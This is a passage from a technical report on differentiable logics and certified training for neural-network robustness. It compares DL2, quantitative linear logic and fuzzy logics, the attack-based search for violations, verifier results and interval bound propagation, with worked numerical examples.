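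- a and b: (1/p) · ln(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b))
- a or b: −(1/p) · ln(e^(−p·a) + e^(−p·b))

The constant p is called the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger violation and "or" approaches the smaller one. QLL takes its name from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s. Linear logic has two versions of "and", and in QLL the second is plain addition, used for independent quantities.

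With p = 1, the QLL formula for "and" gives cross-entropy when the condition is that the correct class scores at least as high as every class, itself included. The loss is then the logarithm of the sum of e^(s_i − s_c) over all classes i, where s_c is the score of the correct class. With two classes it reduces to ln(1 + e^(−m)), the formula from the beginning of the report. So if the attack also uses this loss, QLL at p = 1 turns classification robustness into the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues. A higher p gives a sharper version of the loss, whose slope approaches zero sooner on examples that are already classified correctly. At the small two-input network's worst margin of 0.4, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.40 for cross-entropy, −0.12 for QLL with p = 5, and 0 for DL2.

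### One "and", four ways

The table gives the loss and its slopes with respect to a and b, the violations of the two parts of a condition. In the first case, a = −0.4 and b = 0.3, so the first part holds and the second fails. In the second case, training is assumed to have fixed the second part, so b = −0.1 and the whole condition holds. The row for Varnai and Dimarogonas has its sign flipped to match the others.

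| | Loss at (−0.4, 0.3) | Slopes | Loss at (−0.4, −0.1) | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.300 | 0 and 1 | −0.100 | 0 and 1 |
| DL2 | 0.300 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.300 | −0.002 and 0.996 | −0.100 | −0.001 and 1.004 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.306 | 0.03 and 0.97 | −0.060 | 0.18 and 0.82 |

While one part of the property fails, the choice of rule hardly matters, because all four losses are about 0.3 and nearly all of the gradient goes to the failing part.

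Once both parts hold, DL2's loss and its gradient are zero, so training gets no further signal from this input, whether the condition holds by 0.1 or by a millionth. This is a problem for robustness because the next update for another image may make the condition fail again. QLL's gradient stays nonzero, with 82 percent of it on the part that holds by less. A DL2 user can get some of this effect by requiring more than necessary, for example t + 0.5 ≤ t′, but then has to choose the extra amount.

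A flat loss also makes the attack harder, because the attack needs a slope to find a violation near an input where the condition holds. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by having the attack minimise the loss of the negated formula. Here the negation is "a > 0 or b > 0", whose DL2 loss at (−0.4, −0.1) is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This loss has a slope there, but the training step still has none.

Flinkow and colleagues separated this effect from the treatment of "and" by training on a property with a single comparison, for which QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure are the same function. Both led to networks that a verifier could prove correct more often than those trained with DL2. The researchers suspect the cause is the vanishing slopes, together with the similar scales of cross-entropy and the two better losses.

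The small negative slopes in the third row follow from the properties that Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted their "and" to have, and are not rounding errors. There were six, including that multiplying every part by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant. They proved that under any rule with all six, the result must sometimes get worse when a part gets better. For example, on their scale, where positive is good, with ν = 3 and one part fixed at −1, the result climbs to about −0.92 as the other part rises from −1 to −0.6. It then falls back to −0.97 by the time that part reaches 0, and keeps falling towards −1. A gradient method that starts where the result is falling gets a slight push to make the second part fail.

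### Shadow-lifting and a theorem about what is impossible

Varnai and Dimarogonas call the property that prevents shadowing "shadow-lifting". An "and" has it if, at any point where all the parts share the same nonzero value, improving any one of them improves the result. The minimum and the maximum lack this property. QLL meets a stronger condition, since its slope for each part is positive at every finite value.

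Two other properties, idempotence and associativity, seem just as reasonable. An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative if "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)". The "and" of ordinary logic has both properties, but no "and" on the real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

Two lists of values illustrate Varnai and Dimarogonas's argument: 1, 1, 1.01 and 1, 1.01, 1.01. If the "and" is associative and idempotent, repeated values merge, so both lists reduce to 1, 1.01 and must give the same result. But shadow-lifting requires the second list to score higher, since one of its parts is better and none is worse. If the "and" is also smooth and ignores the order of the parts, each part has a slope of one third, so the results should be about 1.0033 and 1.0067.

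Each logic therefore gives something up:

| "And" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | no | yes | yes |

Without idempotence, writing a condition twice changes the loss. In DL2, a violation of 0.3 becomes 0.6, which doubles the condition's weight in training. In QLL with p = 5, it becomes 0.44, because repeating a part adds (ln 2)/p. But the total slope is still 1, so repeating the condition does not change training if it is the only one in the loss. Without associativity, the loss depends on how the parts are grouped. Under Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule, parts of 1, 1 and 2 give 1.047 if the two ones are combined first, and 1.022 if a 1 and the 2 are combined first. They address this by combining all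 the parts in one step, but nesting one "and" inside another still gives a different loss from writing a flat list.

DL2's "yes" in the last column means less than it seems to, because the definition excludes the value 0, which DL2 gives to every condition that holds. The sum preserves each part's slope, but a comparison that holds has zero slope.

The evidence that shadow-lifting helps is mixed. Varnai and Dimarogonas had a simulated robot learn to visit two regions every four seconds, with 25 runs per setting. The robot succeeded 20 to 25 percent sooner with their shadow-lifting measure than with the minimum. But when it started without guidance, it found a workable path in 84 percent of runs with the minimum and only 60 percent with the new measure. With an older shadow-lifting measure based on averages, it succeeded in 48 percent of runs without guidance and 28 percent with weak guidance,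 where the other two measures always led to success. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the older measure rewards progress on a single part too generously. The learning algorithm worked by trying random variations, so the results apply only indirectly to gradient descent.

Flinkow and colleagues did use gradient descent, and they took their results as support for shadow-lifting because the fuzzy logics did worse than DL2, QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure. Their own comparison weakens that reading, since the product logic, which is shadow-lifting, did about as well as Gödel's, which is not. They acknowledge that the choice of number range may account for much of the difference between the fuzzy logics and the other three.

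### What a low loss means

The DL2 loss is provably zero if and only if the formula is true at the point where the loss is evaluated. A loss of zero at a particular altered photo therefore means that the condition holds for that photo, whether or not it holds for nearby photos.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, call this kind of result nearly useless because in practice the loss is never exactly zero. That is true of the average over a training set but less so of a single input, where the cut-off in max(t − t′, 0) often produces an exact zero. Their stronger objection is that the theorem gives no meaning to nonzero losses, so it doesn't explain why lowering the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 should be progress. In the aircraft example, a loss of 0.0004 went with a violation of 0.05. If "and" had joined the same four comparisons, the same loss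 would have meant that no violation exceeded 0.0004.

QLL has a corresponding theorem for infinite p, where "and" is the maximum and "or" the minimum. The loss is then at most zero exactly when the formula holds. If a comparison has a value of exactly 0, both it and its negation count as true, so the aircraft rule would pass when "clear of conflict" ties for the highest score.

Training uses a finite p, though, because with infinite p the slopes for all but the worst part would vanish. With finite p, the value of the soft "and" is never below the largest violation, so if it is zero or less, every part holds. But it can also be positive when every part holds. For example, with p = 5 and a = b = −0.1, the loss is about 0.04.

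The soft "or" can give a negative loss, which is supposed to mean that the condition holds, even when every part fails. With p = 5 and a = b = 0.1, both parts fail, but the formula gives 0.1 − (ln 2)/5, or about −0.04. The error can be as large as (ln n)/p, where n is the number of parts. For the aircraft rule, which has four comparisons, that is 0.28 at p = 5, so if all four fail by 0.2, the loss is −0.08. Łukasiewicz's logic has a similar fault, since two half-true statements joined by "or" come out fully true.

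Raising p shrinks the error but brings back the near-zero slopes that the soft rules were meant to prevent. With p = 50, the error for the aircraft rule is at most 0.03, but in the earlier example with both parts satisfied, the slope for the part at −0.4 falls from 0.18 to less than a millionth. It is simpler to train with a moderate p and then re-evaluate the formula with the true maximum and minimum before counting the condition as met.

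Capucci and colleagues took a different route and changed what it means for a formula to hold. In ordinary logic a formula has a proof or it doesn't. In their version every proof has a numerical strength, and the provability of a formula is the highest strength that any of its proofs can reach. The network's outputs at the input enter as axioms, and each one's strength is e to the power of minus the output. Their adequacy theorem then states that

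provability of the formula = e^(−loss)

for any p. Suppose that two parts both have a loss of 0, which corresponds to a strength of 1. With p = 1, the loss of "A and B" is ln 2, or 0.69. The rules for proofs combine the two strengths into 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is e^(−0.69).

This gives every value of the loss a meaning, and lowering the loss always raises provability. It also suits properties with arbitrary limits. If a score may move by at most 10, a network that moves it by 10.01 is hardly worse than one that moves it by 9.99, though a yes-or-no test fails the first and passes the second. But even with the theorem, a low soft loss doesn't guarantee that the property holds in the ordinary sense. With infinite p, a provability of 1 or more would mean that the formula holds, but the false "or" above has a provability of 1.04.

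The theorem also covers only formulas without "for all" over a continuous region. A formula can include "for all ten classes", which is just ten conditions joined by "and", but not "for all x′ within ε of x", which is what makes a property a robustness property. Capucci and colleagues leave that part to the attack, outside the logic, and plan to add it later by treating "for all" as a kind of integral. Flinkow and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the value of the loss to the property.

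Proofs about these rules can also contain errors. Affeldt and colleagues wrote out the fuzzy logics, DL2 and the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, and confirmed which logics are shadow-lifting. The proof for DL2 is trivial because every slope of a sum is 1. For the robotics measure, they found that the published argument covered only one of the two difficult cases and didn't mention a rule about limits that it needs. They supplied the missing case, and the result still held. They also found mistakes in their own earlier rescaling of comparisons for fuzzy logics, which had seemed too obvious to need a proof. These proofs concern only the translation rules, so proving that DL2 is shadow-lifting doesn't show that a network trained with it is robust.

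### Balancing the logic against accuracy

A network can satisfy many robustness properties by ignoring its input. If its scores never change, standard robustness holds perfectly, and the classifier is worthless. Training therefore minimises a sum:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · logic loss

The prediction loss is usually cross-entropy on the original example, and the weight λ sets how much the property counts. With a very small λ, the network learns to classify but does not learn to satisfy the property, and with a very large λ the opposite happens.

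A good value for one logic can be useless for another. In the aircraft example, DL2's loss was 0.0004 for a violation that QLL's hard version would score as 0.05. The right weight also shifts during training as the two losses fall at different speeds. Flinkow and colleagues therefore recompute it from the gradients:

λ = α · (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the logic gradient)

They fixed α at 0.5, which keeps the weighted logic gradient half as long as the prediction gradient. If the prediction gradient has length 2 and the logic gradient has length 5, then λ is 0.2 and the weighted logic gradient has length 1. If the logic gradient later shrinks to 0.1 while the prediction gradient stays at 2, λ rises to 10, which keeps the weighted length at 1. Multiplying a logic loss by 1,000 therefore doesn't change its weighted gradient, which makes comparisons between logics fairer.

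With α = 0.5, accuracy wins any serious conflict. Under plain gradient descent, a small enough step always lowers the prediction loss, because the logic gradient can cancel at most half of the prediction gradient. The logic loss falls only if the angle between the two gradients is less than 120 degrees. When they disagree more than that, the step makes the property slightly worse. (The experiments used AdamW, a variant that rescales each weight's step, so this holds only roughly there.)

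The method has a weakness where the logic loss is flat. If every example in a batch satisfies its condition, DL2's gradient has length zero, so the formula divides by zero and the software needs a special case. If a single example still fails slightly, the formula scales its gradient up until it affects training as much as a whole batch of failures did earlier. QLL's gradient doesn't vanish in this way, but the same scaling keeps its effect on training from fading, even when every condition holds comfortably. Flinkow and colleagues didn't tune α separately for each logic, so a different value might have changed the ranking.

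## Training on violations found by attack

A logic loss applies to one input at a time, but a robustness property covers every input in a region. Researchers therefore search the region for an input that violates the condition, compute the logic loss there, and update the weights to reduce it.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) report in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* that the constraints had no major effect on training in their earlier experiments, where they computed the logic losses only on the training data. This showed them how important it is to search for violations, since the training data may contain too few to learn from.

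### DL2's training loop

For a formula φ and a region around each training example x, Fischer and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, use PGD to look for the input z in the region that minimises L(not φ), the loss of the negated formula.
3. Compute L(φ) at that z, and move the weights one step in the direction that lowers it.

Step 2 works because a DL2 loss is zero exactly when its formula holds. If the search brings L(not φ) to zero, "not φ" holds at z, so z is a counterexample. Otherwise, φ holds at the z the search returns, so L(φ) is zero and only the ordinary prediction loss changes the weights.

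With ten classes, "not φ" means that one of the nine wrong classes beats the correct one. DL2 turns this "or" into a product of the correct class's nine leads over the others. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the product divided by that factor, so a lead of 0.5 has ten times the slope of a lead of 5. The search therefore concentrates on the wrong classes that are closest to winning. PGD uses only the sign of the slope for each input value, so a tiny product doesn't shrink its steps.

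The region needs separate treatment. Written out in full, φ is "if z is within ε of x, then the condition holds", and its negation is "z is within ε of x, and the condition fails". DL2 turns this "and" into a sum:

max(|z − x| − ε, 0) + (loss for "the condition fails")

A search that minimises the sum can leave the region. For example, the small two-input network with margin h1 − h2 − 0.6 is robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.5. Its lowest margin within that radius is 0.4, at (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is also 0.4. At (0.3, 0.3) the margin is 0 and the distance exceeds the radius by 0.2, so the sum is only 0.2. The search would end at a point like this, which the property doesn't cover. With images, the imbalance between margin and distance can be much larger, because a pixel between 0 and 1 can exceed a radius of 0.1 by at most 0.9, while class scores can differ by 10 or more.

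PGD's projection avoids this by keeping every candidate inside the region, and it works for any region that is quick to project onto. Fischer and colleagues used cubes around images and straight lines between pairs of training images, along which the network's output should change evenly from one image to the other. For a Lipschitz property, they search over two images at once for a pair whose scores differ too much for the distance between them.

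### Searching where the condition already holds

Later work mostly searches for the input that maximises L(φ) instead of the one that minimises L(not φ). The two searches are not equivalent under DL2's rules.

Changing the constant 0.6 in the small network to 1.1 makes the margin m = h1 − h2 − 1.1. The worst margin within 0.5 of (1, 1) falls from 0.4 to −0.1, again all along the edge where x2 = 0.5, so the network is no longer robust. The DL2 loss for "class A scores at least as high as class B" is max(−m, 0). If PGD starts at (1, 1), where the margin is 0.9, or at the random point (1.2, 0.8), where it is 0.5, this loss is zero at and near the starting point. Its gradient there is also zero, so a search that maximises the loss stays where it started and finds no violation, and the logic loss changes no weights.

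Only a start that already violates the condition would help. The violating strip covers about 5 percent of the square, so 20 random starts have about a two in three chance of hitting it at least once. The odds are far worse in an image. If a violation needs each of 20 pixels to be in the lowest tenth of its allowed range, a random start has a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding it.

The loss of the negated formula is max(m, 0), apart from a constant that applies only at an exact tie. At (1, 1) the loss is 0.9, and it decreases as both inputs fall. With steps of 0.2, the search moves to (0.8, 0.8), then (0.6, 0.6), and then, after projection, (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1. From (1.2, 0.8) it reaches (1.2, 0.5), where the margin is also −0.1. The search always succeeds on this network because the margin rises with x2 everywhere in the region, so the search keeps lowering x2 until it reaches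 the edge.

The DL2 loss at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1, and its derivative with respect to the constant −1.1 is −1. One gradient step of size 0.5 on this loss alone raises the constant to −0.6, which restores the original, robust network.

DL2's own search has a smaller weakness, which is that it stops at the first violation instead of looking for a worse one, because L(not φ) becomes flat as soon as the condition fails. A loss that slopes on both sides of the boundary avoids both problems. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow and colleagues maximise L(φ), which works because the QLL loss always has a slope. *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) illustrates the same idea by replacing max(v, 0), where v is the violation, with the smooth function ln(1 + e^v). This function has a slope of 0.29 at the starting point (1,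 1), where v = −0.9.

### Why gradient searches miss violations

Even a loss with a slope everywhere doesn't guarantee that a search will find a violation in a deep network. Each ReLU that switches on or off changes the slope of the margin, so the margin can have many separate dips. Suppose that along one input the margin falls to 0.2 at x = 0.25, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6, and then falls to −0.1 at x = 0.9. A search that starts to the left of 0.6 and takes small steps ends up in the shallow dip and misses the violation. Random restarts help a great deal here, since ten of them would all start to the left of 0.6 less than 1 percent of the time. They help less if the dip containing the violation is narrow in hundreds of directions.

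The search can also fail if its steps are so large that they jump over a dip, or too few to reach the bottom. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size according to its progress, with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 restarts. They doubled the number of steps for testing.

Training does not correct the network at a point where its search misses a violation. If testing uses the same kind of search, it is likely to miss the same violations, which makes the attack-tested rate too high.

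### What a verifier found afterwards

According to Capucci and colleagues, all logic losses share the claim that lowering the loss drives the network to satisfy the formula. A verifier can test this claim after training. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits three times, once in the ordinary way, once with DL2 and once with a fuzzy-logic loss. The property required the score of the correct digit to stay at 3.0 or more for every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Both networks trained with a logic loss satisfied the property 100 percent of the time when tested by attack.

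They then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 random test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table shows the number of images for which Marabou proved the property, found a counterexample, or ran out of time, in that order. They checked the same three networks at every radius.

| Radius | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
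| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

The published verified rates at radius 0.4 are 20.51 percent for DL2 (73 of 356 images) and 9.22 percent for fuzzy logic (27 of 293). According to a footnote, these rates cover only the images that Marabou settled in time. If unresolved images count as failures, as they should in a verified rate, the rates fall to 14.6 and 5.4 percent. The correction is also sizeable at smaller radii. At 0.2, it lowers DL2's rate from 92.98 to 76.8 percent.

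Because some images are unresolved, the property could hold on between 14.6 and 43.4 percent of the 500 images for the DL2 network and between 5.4 and 46.8 percent for the fuzzy-logic network, so the fuzzy-logic network could be the better one.

The attack-tested rate of 100 percent was far too high. Marabou found counterexamples that the attack had missed for 283 of the 500 images with DL2 and 266 with fuzzy logic. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to the search, whose settings may have been poor. But they also had the search maximise the loss of the formula, and both losses are flat once the score reaches 3.0, which can stall the search. A stalled search on the small network is probably the better explanation, and the 2026 experiments support it.

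The logic losses did improve the networks. At radius 0.2, the verifier proved the property for 384 images after DL2 training and for 3 after ordinary training. Training at a larger radius than needed looks like a good idea here, though it lowered accuracy from 96.50 percent to 93.07 percent with DL2 and to 94.87 percent with fuzzy logic.

Still, the property is weaker than robustness. It depends only on the correct digit's score, so a network that gives every digit a score of 5 satisfies it without recognising anything. Flinkow and colleagues chose it because Marabou couldn't handle probabilities, and because comparing the correct digit with all the others would have needed ten queries per image instead of one.

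### The 2026 comparison

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues ran a larger experiment with QLL, DL2, the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure and four fuzzy logics. They trained every network five times from different random seeds and measured the attack-tested rate with two attacks. One used the same logic as training. The other used the QLL loss for every network, so that a flat training loss couldn't also disable the attack.

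The table shows some of the results as averages in percent. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs. QLL has a hardness of p = 5.

| Property and training | Accuracy | Attack with own loss | Attack with QLL loss | Verified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits: Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Digits: DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
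| Digits: QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |
| Footwear: ordinary | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Footwear: DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| Footwear: QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Dice: ordinary | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dice: DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Dice: QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 |

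For the digits, the property was classification robustness at radius 0.2. Gödel's logic had the highest rate under an attack using its own loss, at 94.7 percent. But the verifier proved robustness for none of the images and left only 0.4 percent unresolved, so it found counterexamples for nearly all of them. The QLL-based attack also exposed this weakness, cutting the rate to 0.3 percent. QLL's attack-tested rate was much lower, at 67.7 percent, but its verified rate was by far the highest, at 46.0 percent.

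The true rate lies between the verifier's result and the QLL-based attack's. On the digits, the true average is between about 46 and 68 percent for QLL and between about 10 and 23 percent for DL2. QLL therefore did better on average even if every unresolved image is counted in DL2's favor. These ranges are approximate because the verifier checked only a random sample of the test images. Results also varied widely between runs. DL2's standard deviation of 21.6 around an average of 10.4 suggests that one run went well and four achieved almost nothing. QLL's spread was 23.2 points, so a single training run could turn out much better or worse than the average.

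The footwear property concerns Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. If the image shows a garment, its class must score higher than every footwear class, and if it shows footwear, its class must score higher than every garment class. The network may still confuse a coat with a shirt. QLL had a large lead, with 87.2 percent verified at radius 0.1, and a softer version with p = 1 reached 97.4 percent with an accuracy of 84.4 percent. The QLL-based attack put an upper bound of about 62 percent on DL2's result.

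The dice results are much weaker. Each photo shows three faces of a die, and the network must report which. Opposite faces are never visible together, so the rule requires the network to report exactly one of each opposite pair, for changes to the photo of up to 4/255. The data set has 340 photos, 68 of them for testing, so QLL's 14.7 percent is about ten photos and ordinary training's 6.2 percent is about four. The spread between runs is larger than this difference. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did no better than ordinary training.

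The methods differed more clearly on a looser rule, which only forbids reporting both faces of a pair. The verified rate was 12.4 percent after ordinary training, 13.5 with DL2, and about 70 to 83 with QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure, depending on their constants. In March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan had reported 100 percent for an early version of the new logic on this kind of rule, but with a lower accuracy of 78.9 percent. They did not report the spread between runs, so the later averages are safer to rely on.

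The property with a single comparison gives the cleanest test of the flat-loss explanation. It required the correct digit's score to stay above a threshold at radius 0.1. When each network was attacked using its own loss, the attack-tested rate was 100 percent for DL2, QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure. The verified rates were 24.2 percent for DL2 and 93.4 percent for the other two. Whether the search can still move when the condition holds seems to matter more than exactly how the loss expresses "and".

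The verifier again had 30 seconds per image. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels (a convolutional layer applies the same small pattern of weights across the whole image) and a small fully connected part. Flinkow and colleagues kept them small so that Marabou could finish, and they call the experiments "purely demonstrative". The experiments don't show whether QLL's advantage would hold on a large network.

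### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false, so training can satisfy it by making P false. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, with ten rules about similar classes. Under one rule, if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it must give "dog" at least as high a probability as "frog". With Łukasiewicz's logic, the attack-tested rate rose from 37 to 97 percent, but accuracy fell from 63 to 19 percent. The network had learned to keep the probability of "cat" low even for pictures of cats, so the rule no longer applied. DL2 avoided this problem, raising the attack-tested rate to 62 percent and accuracy slightly, to 66 percent.

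A network can satisfy an if-then rule by making the "if" part false, and its accuracy doesn't always show this. When networks were trained on a rule about even and odd digits, four fuzzy logics reached satisfaction rates above 99 percent under attack with hardly any loss of accuracy. But one half of the rule never applied, because its "if" part was always false. It is therefore useful to also count how often the "if" part is true when training with such a rule. Robustness properties avoid this problem because their "if" part concerns only the input, which the network doesn't control.

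### The drone controller

In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues trained the gliding-drone controller on four rules, one at a time. The controller is a regression network, which outputs a number rather than a class, and has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs. Their PGD search took 50 steps from each of 80 random starts inside a hyper-rectangle.

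The table compares ordinary training with DL2. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the correct output, as a share of the output's normal range.

| Rule | Attack-tested, ordinary | Attack-tested, DL2 | Error, ordinary | Error, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Near the line, at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0% | 95.3% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
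| Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95.3% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Near the line: Lipschitz limit of 0.3 | 0% | 71.9% | 3.0% | 15.4% |

Fuzzy logic did about as well as DL2 on the first rule and a little worse on the next two. On the Lipschitz rule it reached 93.8 percent, but the error grew to 18 percent of the range. All the rates are multiples of 1/64, so the test set probably had only 64 points.

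The gains are large, but the error almost doubles for the easiest rule and grows fivefold for the Lipschitz limit. The four rules require, respectively, an output of at least 0.187, between 0.184 and 0.190, at most 0.187, and nearly constant. A controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all of them everywhere but doesn't steer, so some increase in error is to be expected. The error doesn't measure how far the drone would stray from its path, which depends on when the mistakes happen.

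These are attack-tested rates, and the MNIST results show how far such rates can be from verified ones.

### What the method has going for it

A logic loss needs only gradients, so it works with almost any architecture. The traffic-sign classifier in the 2024 comparison contained a module that learns to rotate and crop the image, and it trained with a logic loss without special treatment. The search also scales well. Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to search for inputs to ResNet-50, a large image classifier, that satisfy a formula, and the searches usually finished within 40 seconds. Adding a search made each pass through the data about ten times slower in their training, but this is still feasible on large networks.

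Flinkow and colleagues applied DL2's rule about groups of classes to traffic signs, so that a misclassified speed limit sign would at least be labeled as another speed limit. The rate at which the rule held under attack rose from 63.6 percent to between 88.6 and 94.2 percent, depending on the logic, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. This training suits a company that wants its network's mistakes to be less embarrassing and doesn't need a proof.

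A logic loss can even replace labels, because a formula can constrain the network's output on unlabelled examples. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to compute shortest distances in a graph without giving it any correct distances. Their formula only required the starting node to have distance 0, no distance to be negative, neighbours' distances to differ by at most 1, and each other node to have a neighbour one step closer to the start. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct distances and far below the 0.668 of one that always output 1.

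## Training on guaranteed bounds

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every input in the region. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, includes it in the loss, and adjusts the weights to raise the bound.

### From a bound to a loss

Write m(x′) for the margin at x′. A guaranteed lower bound b for the region around x satisfies

b ≤ m(x′) for every x′ within ε of x

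If b is positive, every margin in the region is positive too, so the network classifies all of these inputs correctly. This proves that the network is robust at x. If b is zero or negative, the bound does not show whether the network is robust there.

With more than two classes, the method computes a bound b_i on the correct class's lead over each wrong class i. Cross-entropy at these bounds is

bound loss = ln(1 + the sum of e^(−b_i) over all wrong classes)

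The bound loss, like any loss computed from guaranteed bounds, is never below the true worst-case loss. If it is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every b_i must be positive, so the example is proved robust. An example can also be proved robust at a higher loss. With two wrong classes and a lower bound of 0.1 on the correct class's lead over each, both bounds are positive but the loss is 1.03.

Computing b uses only sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so the software that computes ordinary gradients can also compute how b changes with each weight.

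### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds b by computing a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this simple method could train large networks to be provably robust. Earlier results had suggested that training needed tighter bounds, which take more computation.

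Take one output of a linear layer, z = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + a, and suppose that each x_j lies within r_j of a centre c_j. Write x_j = c_j + d_j, where d_j is between −r_j and r_j. Then

z = (sum of w_j·c_j, plus a) + (sum of w_j·d_j)

The first bracket is fixed. The second is largest when every d_j has its full size r_j and the same sign as w_j, and smallest when every sign is reversed. This gives

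- new centre = sum of w_j·c_j, plus a
- new radius = sum of |w_j|·r_j

The limits of z are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. Computing these limits for a whole layer takes two matrix multiplications, one with the weights and one with their absolute values.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if z lies between l and u, then max(0, z) lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

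For the small two-input network at (1, 1) with radius 0.5, IBP gives:

| Value | Centre | Radius | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The margin is h1 − h2 − 0.6, so it is at least 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6. The loss at this bound is 1.04, while the loss at the true worst margin of 0.4 is 0.51. IBP cannot prove robustness here, although the network is robust.

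The bound is loose because h1 reaches its lower limit only at (0.5, 0.5) and h2 reaches its upper limit only at (1.5, 0.5). IBP keeps the limits of each value but discards how the values depend on each other, so it combines these two limits as if one input could produce both.

Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of this looseness by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 1 and 3, class A scores 2h and class B scores h. Bounding the two scores separately guarantees only a margin of at least 2 − 3 = −1. But the margin is 2h − h = h, so it is at least 1. In their tests, merging gave a small but consistent improvement.

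The main advantage of IBP is its speed. On a small digit classifier, one epoch (a full pass through the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with a seven-step PGD attack and about two minutes with an earlier method based on tighter bounds.

### How training tightens the bound

Training can tighten even a bound as loose as −0.6 by changing the weights. The second ReLU of the small network is h2 = max(0, v1·x1 + v2·x2), with v1 = 1 and v2 = −1. Its upper limit is 1.5·v1 + 0.5·v2, because the positive weight multiplies the largest x1 and the negative weight multiplies the smallest x2. The derivative of the bound loss is 0.97 with respect to v1 and 0.32 with respect to v2.

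One gradient step of size 0.5 on these two weights changes v1 to 0.52 and v2 to −1.16. The upper limit of h2 falls from 1 to 0.19, and the guaranteed margin rises from −0.6 to 0.2, so IBP, which takes little compute, can now prove that the network is robust around this input. The true worst margin is 0.4 both before and after the step, so the network is exactly as robust there as it was.

Gowal and colleagues saw the same effect in full-size networks. They compared the IBP bounds of their trained networks with the results of an exact solver that needs far more computation. The solver had ten minutes per image and fell back on looser bounds when it ran out of time. On digits at radius 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79 percent of test images and the solver certified 91.95 percent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56 and 32.04 percent. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12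 percent and the solver 50.02 percent.

This tightness is specific to the bound used in the loss. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with IBP at radius 0.4. IBP then certified 83 percent of the test images, but CROWN, which is usually much tighter, certified less than 1 percent. Checking a network with a different incomplete method from the one used in training may therefore give a misleadingly poor result.

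### The training recipe

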